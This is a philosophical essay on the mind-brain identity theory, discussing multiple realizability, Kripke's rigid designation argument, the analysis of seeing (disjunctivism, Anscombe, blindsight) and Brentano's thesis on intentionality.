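Lewis objected in a 1969 review of Putnam's paper that no sensible identity theorist would hold the theory Putnam attacked. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says we should expect pain to be one state in men and another in molluscs, and perhaps even to differ between Putnam and himself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains the point with Lewis's example of a lottery. The claims that there is only one winning number, that the winning number is 03, and that the winning number is 61 look inconsistent. They are consistent if there is one winning number per week, and 03 won this week and 61 won last week. Similarly, pain can have just one physical realizer in each kind of animal, and that realizer can be one state in humans and another in molluscs.

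Physics has restricted identities of this sort too. The temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. In a solid, where molecules can only vibrate in place, temperature is something slightly different. A vacuum can also have a temperature, although it contains no molecules. Few people conclude from this that temperature is not physical. Defenders of restricted identities, including Patricia Churchland, ask why pain should be treated differently.

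Jaegwon Kim gave the restriction a general form in 1992. Let *S* be a type of physical structure, *M* a mental state and *P* a physical state:

> If *x* has structure *S*, then *x* is in *M* if and only if *x* is in *P*.

Each structure gets its own law, with a different physical state in place of *P*. Kim calls the result a local reduction, and he thinks most reductions in science are local. He accepts that Putnam's argument rules out a single reduction for all creatures.

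Restricting the identities to a species may not be narrow enough, because brains differ within a species. After an injury, one area of a brain can sometimes take over the work of another, so pain might have different realizers in one person at different times. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson suggest restricting the identities to times as well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the danger is that restricting an identity to one species, then to one person, and then to one moment leaves something close to token identity.

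Smart accepts this and doesn't find it worrying. He thinks types can be broad or narrow. He expects his toothache today to be very like his toothache yesterday, quite like his wife's and somewhat like his cat's, and he is less confident about an extraterrestrial's. He compares toothaches to hedges cut into the shape of peacocks. The peacocks have the same shape from a distance, but their twigs differ up close. This is a good answer to the charge that there is no sharp line between types and tokens, but it doesn't establish that the types will be broad enough for a neuroscientist to say anything interesting about pain.

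Local reductions also create a problem for psychology. Kim thinks they would split it up, because the psychology of human pain and the psychology of octopus pain would be about different states. Psychology might then lose some generalizations. In Zenon Pylyshyn's example, a pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a phone booth and dials a 9 and then a 1. We can confidently predict that he will dial another 1, because we know what he saw, what he knows and what he wants to do. People can learn the emergency number in countless ways, and Pylyshyn thinks the events in their nervous systems may have little in common. A theory that described only those events would therefore leave out the generalization about callers. Kim can reply that each type of structure still has its own generalization, but then it is a coincidence that all of them lead to the same prediction, unless we mention the role that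 the different states share.

### Disjunctive kinds

Another way to save type identity is to identify pain with the disjunction of all its realizers. If pain is realized by C-fibre firing in humans, D-fibre firing in molluscs and a certain network state in robots, then pain is the state of having C-fibre firing or D-fibre firing or that network state. All creatures in pain are in this disjunctive state, so the first premise of Putnam's argument is compatible with type identity.

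Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc without explaining why. Fodor gave a reason in 1974. He thought that the sciences sort things into kinds to state laws about them, and that a long list of unrelated physical states would almost certainly not appear in any law of physics or neuroscience. For example, being a sundial or a quartz watch is a disjunctive property, and if we discover that sundials stop working at night, we learn nothing about quartz watches. A kind is useful because we can use evidence from some of its members to learn about the rest, which we can't rely on doing with a mere list.

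Kim also rejects disjunctive kinds, but while Fodor infers that psychology is not reducible to physical science, Kim infers that it is reducible piece by piece. The identity theorist can question whether reference requires a scientific kind. Smart, for instance, came to think that the colours of objects are objective even though they are disjunctive properties of no interest to creatures with different eyes. But if pain is disjunctive in the same way, we learn much less about its nature from "pain is a brain state" than Smart and Place had hoped.

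### How many real cases there are

All these replies grant that pain has different physical realizers in different animals. Polger thinks the evidence for this is weak. Putnam needs the animals to have exactly the same kind of sensation but different kinds of brain process when they have it, and these two requirements are in tension. The obvious differences in how mammals and molluscs look don't establish either one. Polger points out that one could use the same reasoning to argue that mammals and molluscs can't both have hearts.

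Nick Zangwill objected in 1992 that nobody had proven that different species share mental states. An octopus has different senses and limbs from ours, so its pain will have different causes and effects, unless we describe them very roughly. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made the related point in 1999 that philosophers tend to describe mental states roughly, so that humans and octopuses both count as hungry, but describe brain states in great detail, so that no two species are alike. If we described brain states as roughly as we describe hunger, we might find that the species share a brain state.

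Bechtel and Mundale also argue from how neuroscientists work. Researchers study the visual system of macaques to learn about human vision, which would make little sense if the two species did not process visual information by similar mechanisms. *Neuroscience and multiple realization* (2009) disputes that brain mapping undermines multiple realization. The success of research on macaques is good evidence about primates, but macaques are close relatives of humans, so it is weaker evidence about the octopus, which was Putnam's example.

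Identity theorists also can't describe brain states too roughly. A description that covers both octopuses and humans might specify only what the nerve cells do for the animal, and then it describes a functional state. Putnam warned that the brain-state theory would be empty if its defenders allowed states other than physical-chemical ones without specifying which. Polger answers that the theory identifies sensations with brain processes, not with the molecular processes inside them, so chemical differences alone don't refute it. That is true, but he still needs a description that is neurological and not merely functional.

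The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as a likely example of multiple realization. Humans remember things using the hippocampus, while bees use very different structures called mushroom bodies. It also reports that Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argued in a 2016 book that such cases are less widespread than philosophers had assumed, and questioned whether we have good reason to expect many more. Their view is still a minority position.

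### The rewired ferrets

Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur published a well-known experiment on this question in 2000. They used ferrets in which experimenters had redirected nerve fibres from the retina to the auditory thalamus shortly after birth. The auditory thalamus normally relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex, so in these ferrets the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes.

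The experimenters trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. When they presented lights in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served, the ferrets gave the response for lights. If the ferrets had experienced these lights as sounds, one would expect them to give the response for sounds. The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell apart stripes with different spacing, although it could not resolve stripes as fine as a normal visual pathway can.

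The experimenters also had to rule out that the ferrets were relying on what remained of the normal pathway. According to *Against cortical reorganisation*, they checked this by destroying the lateral geniculate nucleus, the normal relay for vision. The ferrets could still identify the lights as visual, but they lost this ability when the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex as well.

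Defenders of multiple realization can read this as one mental state with two realizers in a single species, since normal ferrets see with their visual cortex and these ferrets saw with their auditory cortex.

Sceptics such as Shapiro reply that the two groups differ in what they can do and have similar brains. The rewired ferrets saw less well than normal ones, so they may not have been in quite the same mental state. Their auditory cortex had also developed some features of a visual cortex, such as groups of cells that respond best to lines at the same angle (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000, *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*).

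The point about poor vision is not very persuasive, since a short-sighted person also sees poorly and we still say that she sees. The point about anatomy is better, because an identity theorist need not claim that seeing always happens in one part of the head. A heart on the right side of the chest is still a heart, and if the rewired tissue came to work like visual cortex, both groups of ferrets may see through the same kind of brain process in different places.

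*Against cortical reorganisation* gives another reason for caution. In the test with lights and sounds, the ferrets only had to detect a light and treat it as visual. Their auditory cortex may have done this by applying a general operation, signal detection, to an unfamiliar input. The experimenters suggested that auditory and visual cortex may process their inputs in similar ways. If so, the experiment provides little evidence that very different brain processes can realize the same mental state. It also provides little evidence about octopuses, because all the tissue was ferret cortex.

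### Kripke on rigid designation

Polger notes that Kripke's argument against the identity theory has the same form as Putnam's. Both philosophers try to show that pains and brain states do not match one to one. Putnam looks for a mismatch among creatures that exist or could exist under the actual laws of nature. Kripke needs only a mismatch in some possible world, meaning some way things could have been.

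His argument depends on the idea of a rigid designator, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible world in which that thing exists. "Venus" is rigid because when we ask what would have happened if Venus had been too dim to see, we are still asking about Venus. "The brightest planet in the evening sky" is not rigid, because in those circumstances another planet would have fitted the description.

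We can set out the argument as follows:

1. "Pain" and "N₁" are both rigid designators.
2. So if pain is N₁, the two terms refer to the same thing in every possible world in which it exists, and it is necessary that pain is N₁.
3. There could have been pain without N₁, or N₁ without pain.
4. So pain is not N₁.

Most of the dispute is about the third line. Kripke can explain away the apparent possibility of water that is not H₂O, but he thinks we cannot explain away the apparent possibility of pain that is not a brain state, because having a pain and feeling one are the same thing.

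Kripke's argument also threatens token identity, because rigid terms can refer to particular events. Suppose we name one of Maria's twinges and the brain event that is supposed to be that twinge. If they are identical, they are necessarily identical, but it seems the brain event could have happened without Maria feeling anything. An identity theorist who adopts token identity to answer Putnam therefore still has to answer Kripke.

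An identity theorist can deny that "pain" is rigid. If "pain" refers to whatever fills a certain causal role, it works like "the winning number", and it could have referred to something else if our brains had been organized differently. On this view, pain is N₁ but might not have been, as Place, Feigl and Smart believed. It also follows that N₁ could have occurred without being pain, if it had played some other role. Anyone who thinks that a state that hurts could not have failed to be pain will find this hard to accept.

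Smart tries to separate pain from the awareness of it. He follows Armstrong in treating full consciousness as the brain's perception of its own processes. A man could then have a damaged tooth, notice the damage and be agitated by it, without being aware that he was aware of it. In that case, the process we normally feel as pain would occur without his feeling it as pain, which Kripke said was impossible. Whether we should call this a pain is debatable. People sometimes say that a headache went away while they were absorbed in a film, but they could equally say that they stopped noticing it.

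Smart also suggests that the connection between sensations and brain processes is "half contingent". A complete description of a brain process, including its causes and effects, would imply the report of the sensation, but the report would not imply the description, because it doesn't specify what sort of process is going on. This would explain why pain without N₁ seems possible, but not why N₁ without pain does. Smart has to say that anyone who thinks N₁ could occur without pain has not considered a complete enough description.

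According to Polger, most physicalists are unmoved by Kripke's argument because they doubt that everything conceivable is possible. Chalmers and Jackson have since developed a version that doesn't require the identity to be contingent. They argue that if nobody could work out from the physical facts alone that pain is N₁, even a necessary identity leaves the identity theorist in much the same position as someone who believes in non-physical properties. Polger replies that the two positions agree only in denying a logical connection between brain processes and sensations. He adds that science has no non-trivial examples of the reductions Chalmers and Jackson demand, so requiring one for pain is unreasonable.

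## What "seeing" picks out

A person can have a headache whatever is going on around her, so "headache" could at least refer to a state of her brain. But Maria cannot see a bus unless there is a bus, and the bus is in the street, not in her brain. How serious a problem this is for the identity theory depends on what we mean by "see", which English speakers use in at least three ways.

### Three uses of "see"

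In *Seeing and Knowing* (1969), Fred Dretske described a kind of seeing that involves no belief. The forum post *Dretske on seeing* quotes him as saying that a person sees a thing when she visually differentiates it from its immediate surroundings. He means mainly that the thing looks some way to her, and looks different from what is around it. A baby can see a bus in this sense with no idea what a bus is. But someone who stares at a well-camouflaged moth on a tree trunk does not see it, because to her it looks no different from the bark.

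In this sense, anyone who saw the writer Romain Gary saw Ajar, because it makes no difference how we describe the object. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intentionality points out that nobody can see an individual in this sense if the individual does not exist.

Seeing *that* something is so differs from seeing a thing. The philosopher Craig French contrasts seeing a black crow with seeing that the crow is black. Someone who saw Gary in a café without knowing that he used the name Ajar may not have seen that the man in front of her was Ajar. "Sees that" is also factive, meaning that a person can see that something is so only if it is so. If the bus is on time, Maria cannot see that it is late, however convinced she is that it is. She can see that the petrol tank is empty by looking at the gauge, without seeing the tank.

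The third use is seeming to see, which a person can do when nothing is there. Place contrasted "I see a bent oar" with "It looks to me that there is a bent oar". The second sentence makes a smaller claim, so there is less for the speaker to get wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the identity theory, Place used this to explain why people are so rarely mistaken about their own sensations. He still thought such mistakes were possible, because a sensation and a person's awareness of it are two things, and one could occur without the other.

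Smart's example of someone who reports an after-image is a case of seeming to see. So the experiences Smart identified with brain processes did not require an object in front of the person. This leaves open whether the theory also works for the other two uses of "seeing".

### The real dagger and the hallucinated one

Suppose that Macbeth is looking at a dagger on a table, and that his brain is in a certain state, B. On the following night the table is empty, but a drug puts his brain into B again. He seems to see a dagger, and he cannot tell that anything is different. We can then argue as follows:

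1. Macbeth sees a dagger on the first night but not on the second.
2. His brain is in B on both nights.
3. If seeing a dagger were the same thing as being in B, he would see a dagger on both nights.
4. So seeing a dagger is not the same thing as being in B.

The two nights differ in whether there is a dagger on the table, not in how anyone describes it, so this does not repeat the mistake about the professor and the dean.

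The argument only requires that something could in principle put Macbeth's brain into B when no dagger is there, so an identity theorist can't refute the second line by saying that no drug is likely to reproduce B exactly. Identity theorists have no good reason to deny that something could do this, because they think that brain states are physical states, and a physical state can usually have more than one cause.

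So seeing a dagger is not a kind of brain state. Neither is seeing that there is a dagger on the table, since this is false on the second night. But the particular episode of seeing on the first night could still be a process in Macbeth's brain, which we call "seeing a dagger" because of what caused it. Similarly, the sun and a tanning lamp could leave two patches of skin in exactly the same condition, but only the patch exposed to the sun would be sunburnt. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin, and the sun is not part of it.

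If seeing is like sunburn, the same process in Macbeth's brain would not have been an episode of seeing had its cause been different. A similar claim about pain was hard to accept, because it seems that a state that hurts could not have failed to be pain. The claim about seeing is easier to accept, since Macbeth cannot tell by introspection whether he is seeing a dagger.

The dagger also has to cause the brain process in the right way. If a dagger fell on the switch of a machine that made Macbeth hallucinate a dagger, he would be in B because of a dagger, but he would not see it. The right way is difficult to specify exactly, but it presumably involves how light from the dagger affects his eyes, and there is no obvious reason why it should involve anything non-physical.

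"Sees" may instead refer to a relation between a person and a thing, as "touches" does. When Maria touches the bus, her hand is in a certain state, but nobody would say that touching the bus is a state of her hand. If seeing is like touching, Maria's seeing the bus consists of the bus, what goes on in her eyes and brain, and the connection between them. On this view, her seeing the bus includes a brain state but is not itself one. This does not help dualists, because everything involved is physical.

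These two views may not differ much. Just as Lewis separated "pain" from "is in pain", we could let "Maria's visual experience" refer to a process in her brain, and say that "Maria sees the bus" is true when the bus causes this process in the right way. Smart distinguished visual sensations from perceptions, and took a sensation to be something that occurs when a person perceives. On this reading, he can keep his theory of sensations despite the argument about the dagger, and has to give up only the further claim that "sees" by itself refers to a kind of brain state.

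Timothy Williamson would object to dividing up seeing this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009), he thinks that someone who sees that something is so is in a mental state of knowing it, and that this state cannot be analysed into an experience plus some non-mental conditions. If he is right, at least one mental state is not a brain state, since Macbeth can be in B without being in it. An identity theorist can reply by comparing seeing to true belief. If Maria believes the bus is late and it is, her belief is true, but few people think its truth is a mental feature of it. The theorist can say the same about Macbeth, whose mind is in the same condition on both nights although the table is not. Williamson would deny that the cases are alike, and the dagger example does not show who is right, because both sides agree about everything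 that happens in it.

### Disjunctivism

So far we have assumed that Macbeth has the same kind of experience on both nights. Disjunctivists think that seeing a dagger and hallucinating one are different kinds of experience. They accept that Macbeth cannot tell the two apart, but deny that this shows they have the same nature. They can also accept that his brain is in B both times.

The name comes from J. M. Hinton's account of sentences such as "I seem to see a dagger". In 1967 he proposed that this sentence is equivalent to the disjunction "I see a dagger, or I'm having that illusion". Someone who asserts the disjunction reports only that one of two things is happening to them, not which. Smart, by contrast, thought that such a sentence reports something going on in the speaker. If Hinton is right, Macbeth's seeing a dagger and his hallucinating one need not share anything that the sentence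 reports, so there may be nothing for Smart to identify with a brain process.

Paul Snowdon pointed out a weakness in this argument. "She wrote down a number that is either 2 or an odd prime" is a disjunction, but it is equivalent to "She wrote down a prime number", which specifies a single kind of number. So Hinton's disjunction could be equivalent to a report of a single kind of experience. Snowdon thinks Hinton does show that ordinary talk about how things look does not commit us to a common kind. But such talk does not commit us to denying one either, so the question remains open.

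M. G. F. Martin has a more direct argument. He is a naive realist, which means he thinks the things we see are constituents of our experiences of them. When Maria sees a tree, the tree itself is part of her experience. Somebody who hallucinates a tree must then be having a different kind of experience, because there is no tree to be part of it.

Martin thinks that this is how experience seems to us when we reflect on it, and he supports this with an argument about visualising. He thinks that when you visualise an apple, you imagine seeing one. If seeing an apple were a matter of representing one, you could imagine the representation and leave open whether the imagined scene contained an apple. He thinks you cannot do this, because the image itself has an apple in it. Tyler Burge and others are not convinced, and one reply is that whether the scene contains an apple depends on what you are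 supposing, not on the image. Identity theorists have a further reason for caution. They already hold that Maria cannot tell by introspection that her experiences are in her brain, so they will not expect her to tell by introspection whether a tree is part of one.

John McDowell's version is about knowledge. He thinks that if Maria's experience were the same whether she saw the bus or hallucinated it, seeing it would give her no better grounds for believing it was there than hallucinating it would. Many philosophers reply that her grounds may be the same in both cases, but that she knows the bus is there only when she sees it, because the other conditions for knowledge are met only then.

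The main argument against disjunctivism comes from Howard Robinson. He claims that activating the brain processes that occur in seeing could in principle cause a hallucination that the subject could not tell from seeing, and that experiences with the same immediate causes in the brain must be of the same kind. A naive realist can deny the second claim because she thinks that the tree is part of Maria's experience as well as a cause of it, so the brain process is not enough for the experience. An identity theorist would be assuming what naive realists deny if she replied that the brain process *is* the experience rather than a cause of it, so that the experience occurs wherever the process does.

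We can revise the argument to avoid the problem, granting that seeing a dagger requires a dagger. Hallucinating one doesn't seem to require anything outside the brain, so being in B is enough for the experience Macbeth has on the second night. He is also in B on the first night, so he has that experience then too, even if he also has another that requires a dagger.

Martin replies that the character of this hallucination consists only in the fact that the subject cannot tell it from seeing by introspection. Seeing a dagger has this feature too, but he thinks the feature matters only because seeing a dagger matters. This account is hard to apply to animals. As Susanna Siegel has objected, a dog can have visual experiences but does not introspect them, so we cannot explain what its experience is by what it could find out through introspection. Martin also needs to explain why people who hallucinate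 behave so much like people who see. In Scott Sturgeon's example, you will duck if a rock seems to be flying towards you, whether or not there is a rock. The simplest explanation is that the same kind of state makes you duck in both cases.

The revised argument gives good reason to think there is a common state, and an identity theorist can say that "seeming to see a dagger" refers to it. This is compatible with some weaker forms of disjunctivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some disjunctivists allow that seeing and hallucinating have mental features in common, and claim only that seeing also has a mental feature that no hallucination could have.

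### Armstrong on acquiring beliefs

In his work on perception in the 1960s, Armstrong held that to perceive is to come to believe something by means of the senses. On this view, when light from the bus affects Maria's eyes and she comes to believe that there is a bus in front of her, she perceives the bus itself, without first perceiving an inner picture and drawing a conclusion from it. Armstrong could accept everything that scientists say about the long causal chain from the object to the brain and still deny that we perceive only something at the end of it. Philosophers had often taken the chain as evidence for that claim.

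The view suits an identity theorist who thinks that beliefs are brain states, because they can then treat perceiving as acquiring such a state. But it does not remove the difficulty about the dagger. Macbeth may come to believe on both nights that there is a dagger, and we still have to mention the dagger to explain why he sees one only on the first.

Armstrong's account also fits seeing *that* something is so better than it fits seeing a thing. An oar in water can look bent to a woman who knows it is straight, and she does not come to believe that it is bent. Armstrong could say that she is inclined to believe this but her other beliefs prevent her. That may be enough for the oar, but it is less convincing for Dretske's cases. The baby sees the bus because the bus looks some way to the baby, and it is not clear which belief the baby has acquired or is even inclined to acquire.

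Armstrong thought that bodily sensations are also perceptions, of the state of one's own body. A man whose foot has been amputated may still feel a pain in it, and Armstrong would say he is misperceiving his body, much as Macbeth misperceives the table. If Armstrong is right, pain is more like seeing than it first appeared, because it also represents something as being the case.

### Anscombe on the objects of sight

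In a 1965 paper reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, Anscombe (1981) argues that a misunderstanding of grammar tempts us to say that Macbeth, when he hallucinates a dagger, must be seeing *something*, and that since there is no dagger, it must be something in his mind.

She begins with verbs such as "worship" and "think of". The sentence "Maria bit ___" can be true only if we fill the blank with the name of something real. But "The Greeks worshipped Zeus" is true although there was no Zeus. It does not follow that they worshipped something else, such as their idea of Zeus. They had an idea of him but did not worship it.

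Anscombe calls the object of such a verb an intentional object, and she gives it three features. The object need not exist. Not every true description of the object can be used to specify it, since people who worship the sun do not think of themselves as worshipping a mass of hot matter. The description can also be indeterminate. For example, I can think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, even though any man I hit must have a particular height.

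Anscombe argues that verbs of sensation also take intentional objects. A leafy spray has a definite number of leaves, but when someone looks at it, there need not be any number such that they see that number of leaves.

Anscombe thinks there is no answer to the question of what kind of thing an intentional object is, and she compares it to a question about direct objects. If a teacher asks what the sentence "John sent Mary a book" says John sent, the right answer is "a book". It would be silly to ask which book, because the sentence is only an example, and sillier still to conclude that John sent a special kind of entity called a direct object. Similarly, "a dagger" is the right answer to the question of what Macbeth seemed to see, but this does not commit us to the existence of a mental dagger. *Sensation and the Grammar of Life* (2021) therefore describes her enquiry as grammatical and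 not ontological.

Place's argument about after-images was meant to get rid of the same kind of mental object, and Anscombe's analysis supports him on this point. But someone can accept her whole account of the grammar of "seeing" without thinking that Macbeth's experience is a brain process, since a dualist need not believe in mental daggers either.

Anscombe's account also affects the first line of the argument about the dagger. She distinguishes a material use of "see", which requires a real object, from an intentional use, which does not. In the intentional use, Macbeth can truly say that he saw a dagger on both nights, so the argument fails, and "saw a dagger" could refer to something that B is sufficient for. The argument therefore shows only that "see" in its material use, which is the use Dretske was describing, does not refer to a brain state.

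### Seeing without being aware of it

Smart imagines cycling to his university and realising that he has crossed a bridge over a creek, followed a twisty path and avoided the oncoming traffic, but remembers none of it. Armstrong had a similar example of a long-distance truck driver. In one sense the driver sees the road, or he would have crashed. He acquires beliefs about the bends and the other vehicles through his eyes, but he is not aware of acquiring them.

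The driver may instead have been aware of the road at the time and then forgotten, so the example does not establish that a person can see without any awareness. It does show that "the driver saw the bend" can mean either that he took in information about the bend or that he consciously experienced it.

Some patients with brain damage provide stronger evidence that people can respond to visual information without being aware of seeing anything. In 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a man, D.B., who had lost most of the sight in the left half of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his right visual cortex. When they presented lights and simple shapes in the blind area, D.B. said that he did not see them. But when asked to guess, he could point to the lights and tell some of the shapes apart far more accurately than chance. His accuracy surprised him. Weiskrantz called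 this ability blindsight.

D.B.'s performance suggests that he saw the lights in some sense, but he did not see them by Dretske's definition, because they did not look any way to him. He does not clearly fit Armstrong's account either, since he thought he was guessing and that he had no beliefs about where the lights were. The truck driver, unlike D.B., has the beliefs and lacks only the awareness.

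Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is very poor conscious vision. A patient whose experience is faint and unlike ordinary sight may be reluctant to call it seeing, and so may say "no" when an experimenter asks whether he saw anything. He can still do well when choosing between two answers, because he no longer has to decide whether the experience was good enough to count as seeing. If this is right, blindsight does not show that people can see without experience, and it is weaker evidence that "sees" covers two kinds of state.

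This matters for the identity theory because a neuroscientist looking for the brain process identical to seeing has to decide which cases count as seeing. If Weiskrantz is right, the process that lets a person respond to a light need not be the one that makes the light look some way to her. The experiment with rewired ferrets also showed only that the ferrets could respond to lights as lights, not that the lights looked to them as they look to a normal ferret.

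### Whether people see or brains do

Neuroscientists sometimes write that the brain sees, believes or decides. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think this makes no sense. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they call it the mereological fallacy, the mistake of ascribing to a part of something what one can ascribe only to the whole. They credit Anthony Kenny with making the point in 1971, in a paper on what he called the homunculus fallacy, after the imaginary little man in the head who sees for us.

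Bennett and Hacker's reason is that an animal's behaviour shows what it sees. It moves closer to get a better view, looks under a hedge, or leaps away from a predator, and a brain does none of these things. Bennett and Hacker are not behaviourists, and they accept that an animal can see something without showing it. But they think it makes sense to say that something sees only if it also makes sense to say that it behaves as a seeing creature does.

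In 1969, Daniel Dennett wrote that we should distinguish explanations at the level of people from explanations at the "sub-personal" level of brains, as Hornsby reports in *Personal and sub-personal* (2000). Dennett responded to Bennett and Hacker in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007). In the remarks that Bennett and Hacker quote, he agrees that it would be wrong to attribute fully fledged belief or pain to a part of the brain. But he thinks parts of the brain do things similar enough to guessing and believing that we can stretch those words to cover them. A small child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor without really understanding what a doctor is. Similarly, he says, when someone walks towards an open door, some part of her brain can sort of believe that the door is there.

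Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can say that her father is a doctor and point to his office, while no part of a brain can do anything like this. The difference is real, but it does not show that the stretched use is senseless. They admit that scientists have extended words fruitfully before, as when physicists developed a theory of electricity by comparing it to the flow of water, but they complain that Dennett's extension has not produced any comparable theory. Whether they are right depends on the record of neuroscience, so the ordinary use of "believe" cannot settle the matter alone.

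Even if Bennett and Hacker are right that brains don't see, Maria's seeing may still be a brain process. Maria's blushing is a widening of blood vessels in her face, but the blood vessels do not blush. An identity theorist can likewise say that Maria sees and her brain does not, but that what goes on when she has a visual experience is a process in her brain. Bennett and Hacker themselves say that their reasons for denying that the brain is the *subject* of mental states do not rule out that mental states are located in the brain.

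They also argue from location. If we ask where somebody saw Jack, the answer is "in the street", never a part of the cortex. On their view, neuroscientists discover which parts of the brain a person needs in order to see, not where her seeing occurs. But the everyday answer tells us where the person was, which is usually what we want to know. Maria can say she caught her cold "on the train", although the infection is in her nose. The argument is more persuasive about seeing a bus than about having a visual experience, because if seeing is a relation to the bus, it does not take place wholly in Maria's head.

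Bennett and Hacker also object to the idea of token pains, which would be a problem for token identity if they were right. Two maroon armchairs have the same colour, and it would be odd to say each has its own token of maroon. They think two people with a splitting headache in the left temple likewise have the same pain, not two tokens of one type. An identity theorist can avoid arguing about how to count pains by talking, as Smart preferred, of *having* a pain. Maria can stop having her headache at noon while another patient has his until the evening. These are two events with different durations, and each could be a process in a different brain.

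## The objection that matter cannot be about anything

Maria's belief that the bus is late is about a bus, and it is hard to see how anything that happens in brain tissue could be about a bus. *Consciousness and intentionality* puts this crudely as the question of how "this stuff in my skull" could be about anything, however wonderfully organized it is. Beliefs are also true or false, and it sounds odd to call the firing of a nerve cell false.

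The objection turns this puzzle into an argument:

1. Seeing and believing are about things.
2. No material state is about anything.
3. If *a* is *b*, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*.
4. So seeing and believing are not material states.

The argument is valid. Suppose Maria's belief is some material state, *m*. Her belief is about the bus, so by line 3 *m* is about the bus. But by line 2 *m* is not about anything, so her belief cannot be *m*. This reasoning applies to individual beliefs as well as types of belief, so an identity theorist can't avoid it by giving up type identity and keeping token identity. Pointing out that Leibniz's law fails inside reports of belief doesn't help either, because the argument applies the law to the belief itself.

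Few people would reject line 1. Eliminative materialists might, since they hold that our common-sense conception of the mind is "a radically false theory" (Churchland 1981, *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*). But identity theorists want to tell us what beliefs are, so they need beliefs to exist. That leaves line 2 for them to dispute.

We can't establish line 2 by observing that material things such as stones, rivers and kidneys are not about anything, because nobody has claimed that those things are beliefs. Identity theorists claim that certain states of living brains are beliefs, and the two sides disagree about whether those states are about anything. A chemist who tests a thousand minerals, finds that none of them can reproduce, and concludes that rabbits are not made of matter makes the same mistake, since none of the matter he tested was in a rabbit.

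The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intentionality points out that nobody who thinks everything is physical can accept line 2, because on that view some physical things are also mental. Someone who holds that view could accept the weaker claim that only mental things are about anything. But the conclusion doesn't follow from that claim, since brain states might be among the mental things.

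Lee (2004), in *Semantic Properties*, gives a version of the argument that replaces aboutness with truth, reference and other properties to do with meaning. He reports that Paul Churchland responds by denying that brain states lack these properties. Churchland is entitled to deny this, but denial alone leads to a standoff, because some brain states are true or false if beliefs are brain states, and perhaps none are otherwise. To break the standoff, a dualist needs a reason to accept line 2 that does not assume that beliefs are not brain states.

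### What Brentano meant

The usual source for line 2 is Brentano's 1874 remark about physical phenomena. In the same passage he wrote that every mental phenomenon has something as its object, though in different ways. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love or desire, we love or desire something. He concluded that we can define mental phenomena as those that contain an object intentionally within themselves.

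Brentano took the phrase "intentional inexistence" from medieval philosophers. "Inexistence" here means existing in something, although scholars disagree about whether he also meant that the object might not exist at all. Philosophers usually find three claims in the passage: that mental states are directed at things, that these things have intentional inexistence, and that all mental states, and only mental states, are directed at things in this way. Philosophers often call the last claim Brentano's thesis, and the words "only mental states" seem to support line 2.

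In an appendix to the 1911 edition, Brentano doubted whether thinking of something is really a relation to it. If one thing is larger than another, or causes another, both must exist. But if someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist, and if she correctly denies that the thing exists, it does not. He therefore suggested that thinking is only "quasi-relational". Moran (1996), in *Brentano's Thesis*, compares this to saying "I am taller than I was a year ago", which looks like a comparison between two people but involves only one.

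By then Brentano had also stopped saying that we think about special objects in the mind. In a letter of 1905 he insisted that when we think of a horse, we are thinking about a horse, not a "thought-about horse". He later added that a man who promises to marry someone promises to marry a real person.

Moran argues that Brentano did not mean any of this as an argument against materialism. Armstrong thought that he did, and the philosopher Hartry Field wrote that Brentano concluded that materialism must be false. Moran traces their reading to Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher who revived Brentano's thesis in the 1950s. Moran's best evidence is what Brentano meant by "physical phenomenon". Brentano's examples include a colour, a chord that someone hears, warmth and an odour, all of which appear to us in experience. He had little to say about physical processes outside experience. So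 when he wrote that no physical phenomenon has an object, he meant that a colour or a chord is not about anything. He may well have been right, but it doesn't follow that a process in the brain is not about anything. Moran adds that in 1874 Brentano assumed that the mental depends on the physical, and that he became a dualist only later.

Seron disagrees in *Intentionality vs. Psychophysical Identity*, arguing that Brentano's theory of intentionality was itself a form of dualism. He relies partly on notes about the physicist Ernst Mach that Brentano dictated in 1905 and 1906. Mach held that every phenomenon is both mental and physical, and that minds and bodies are only different patterns of relations among sensations. Brentano objected that Mach could not distinguish an act of waiting from the thing awaited. If they were the same, waiting for something would make it happen, and nobody could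 be wrong.

Seron thinks this is not quite fair to Mach, who held that the act and its object are of the same type, not that they are the same thing. The objection also doesn't affect Place or Smart, who could identify Maria's waiting for the bus with a process in her brain but would not identify it with the bus.

The two interpretations are closer than they look, because the dualism that Seron attributes to Brentano concerns phenomena, or how things appear. It is compatible with the view that only one kind of substance exists. Hermann Lotze, an earlier German philosopher whom Seron discusses, held both views, though he thought that the one kind of substance was mental. So even if Seron is right, the passage from 1874 gives us no reason to think that a brain state can't be about anything.

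### Thoughts about what does not exist

In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier believed that a planet called Vulcan orbited closer to the sun than Mercury does. There is no such planet. Le Verrier could think about Vulcan, but neither he nor anything else could collide with it or feel its gravity. This suggests an argument for line 2:

1. A person can think about something that does not exist.
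2. A physical relation holds only between things that exist.
3. So thinking about something is not a physical relation.

The problem remains even if an immaterial soul did Le Verrier's thinking. If every relation needs two existing terms, his soul could not have been related to Vulcan either, because Vulcan did not exist. If some relations can hold when one term does not exist, we need a reason to think that only immaterial things can stand in them, and the argument does not provide one.

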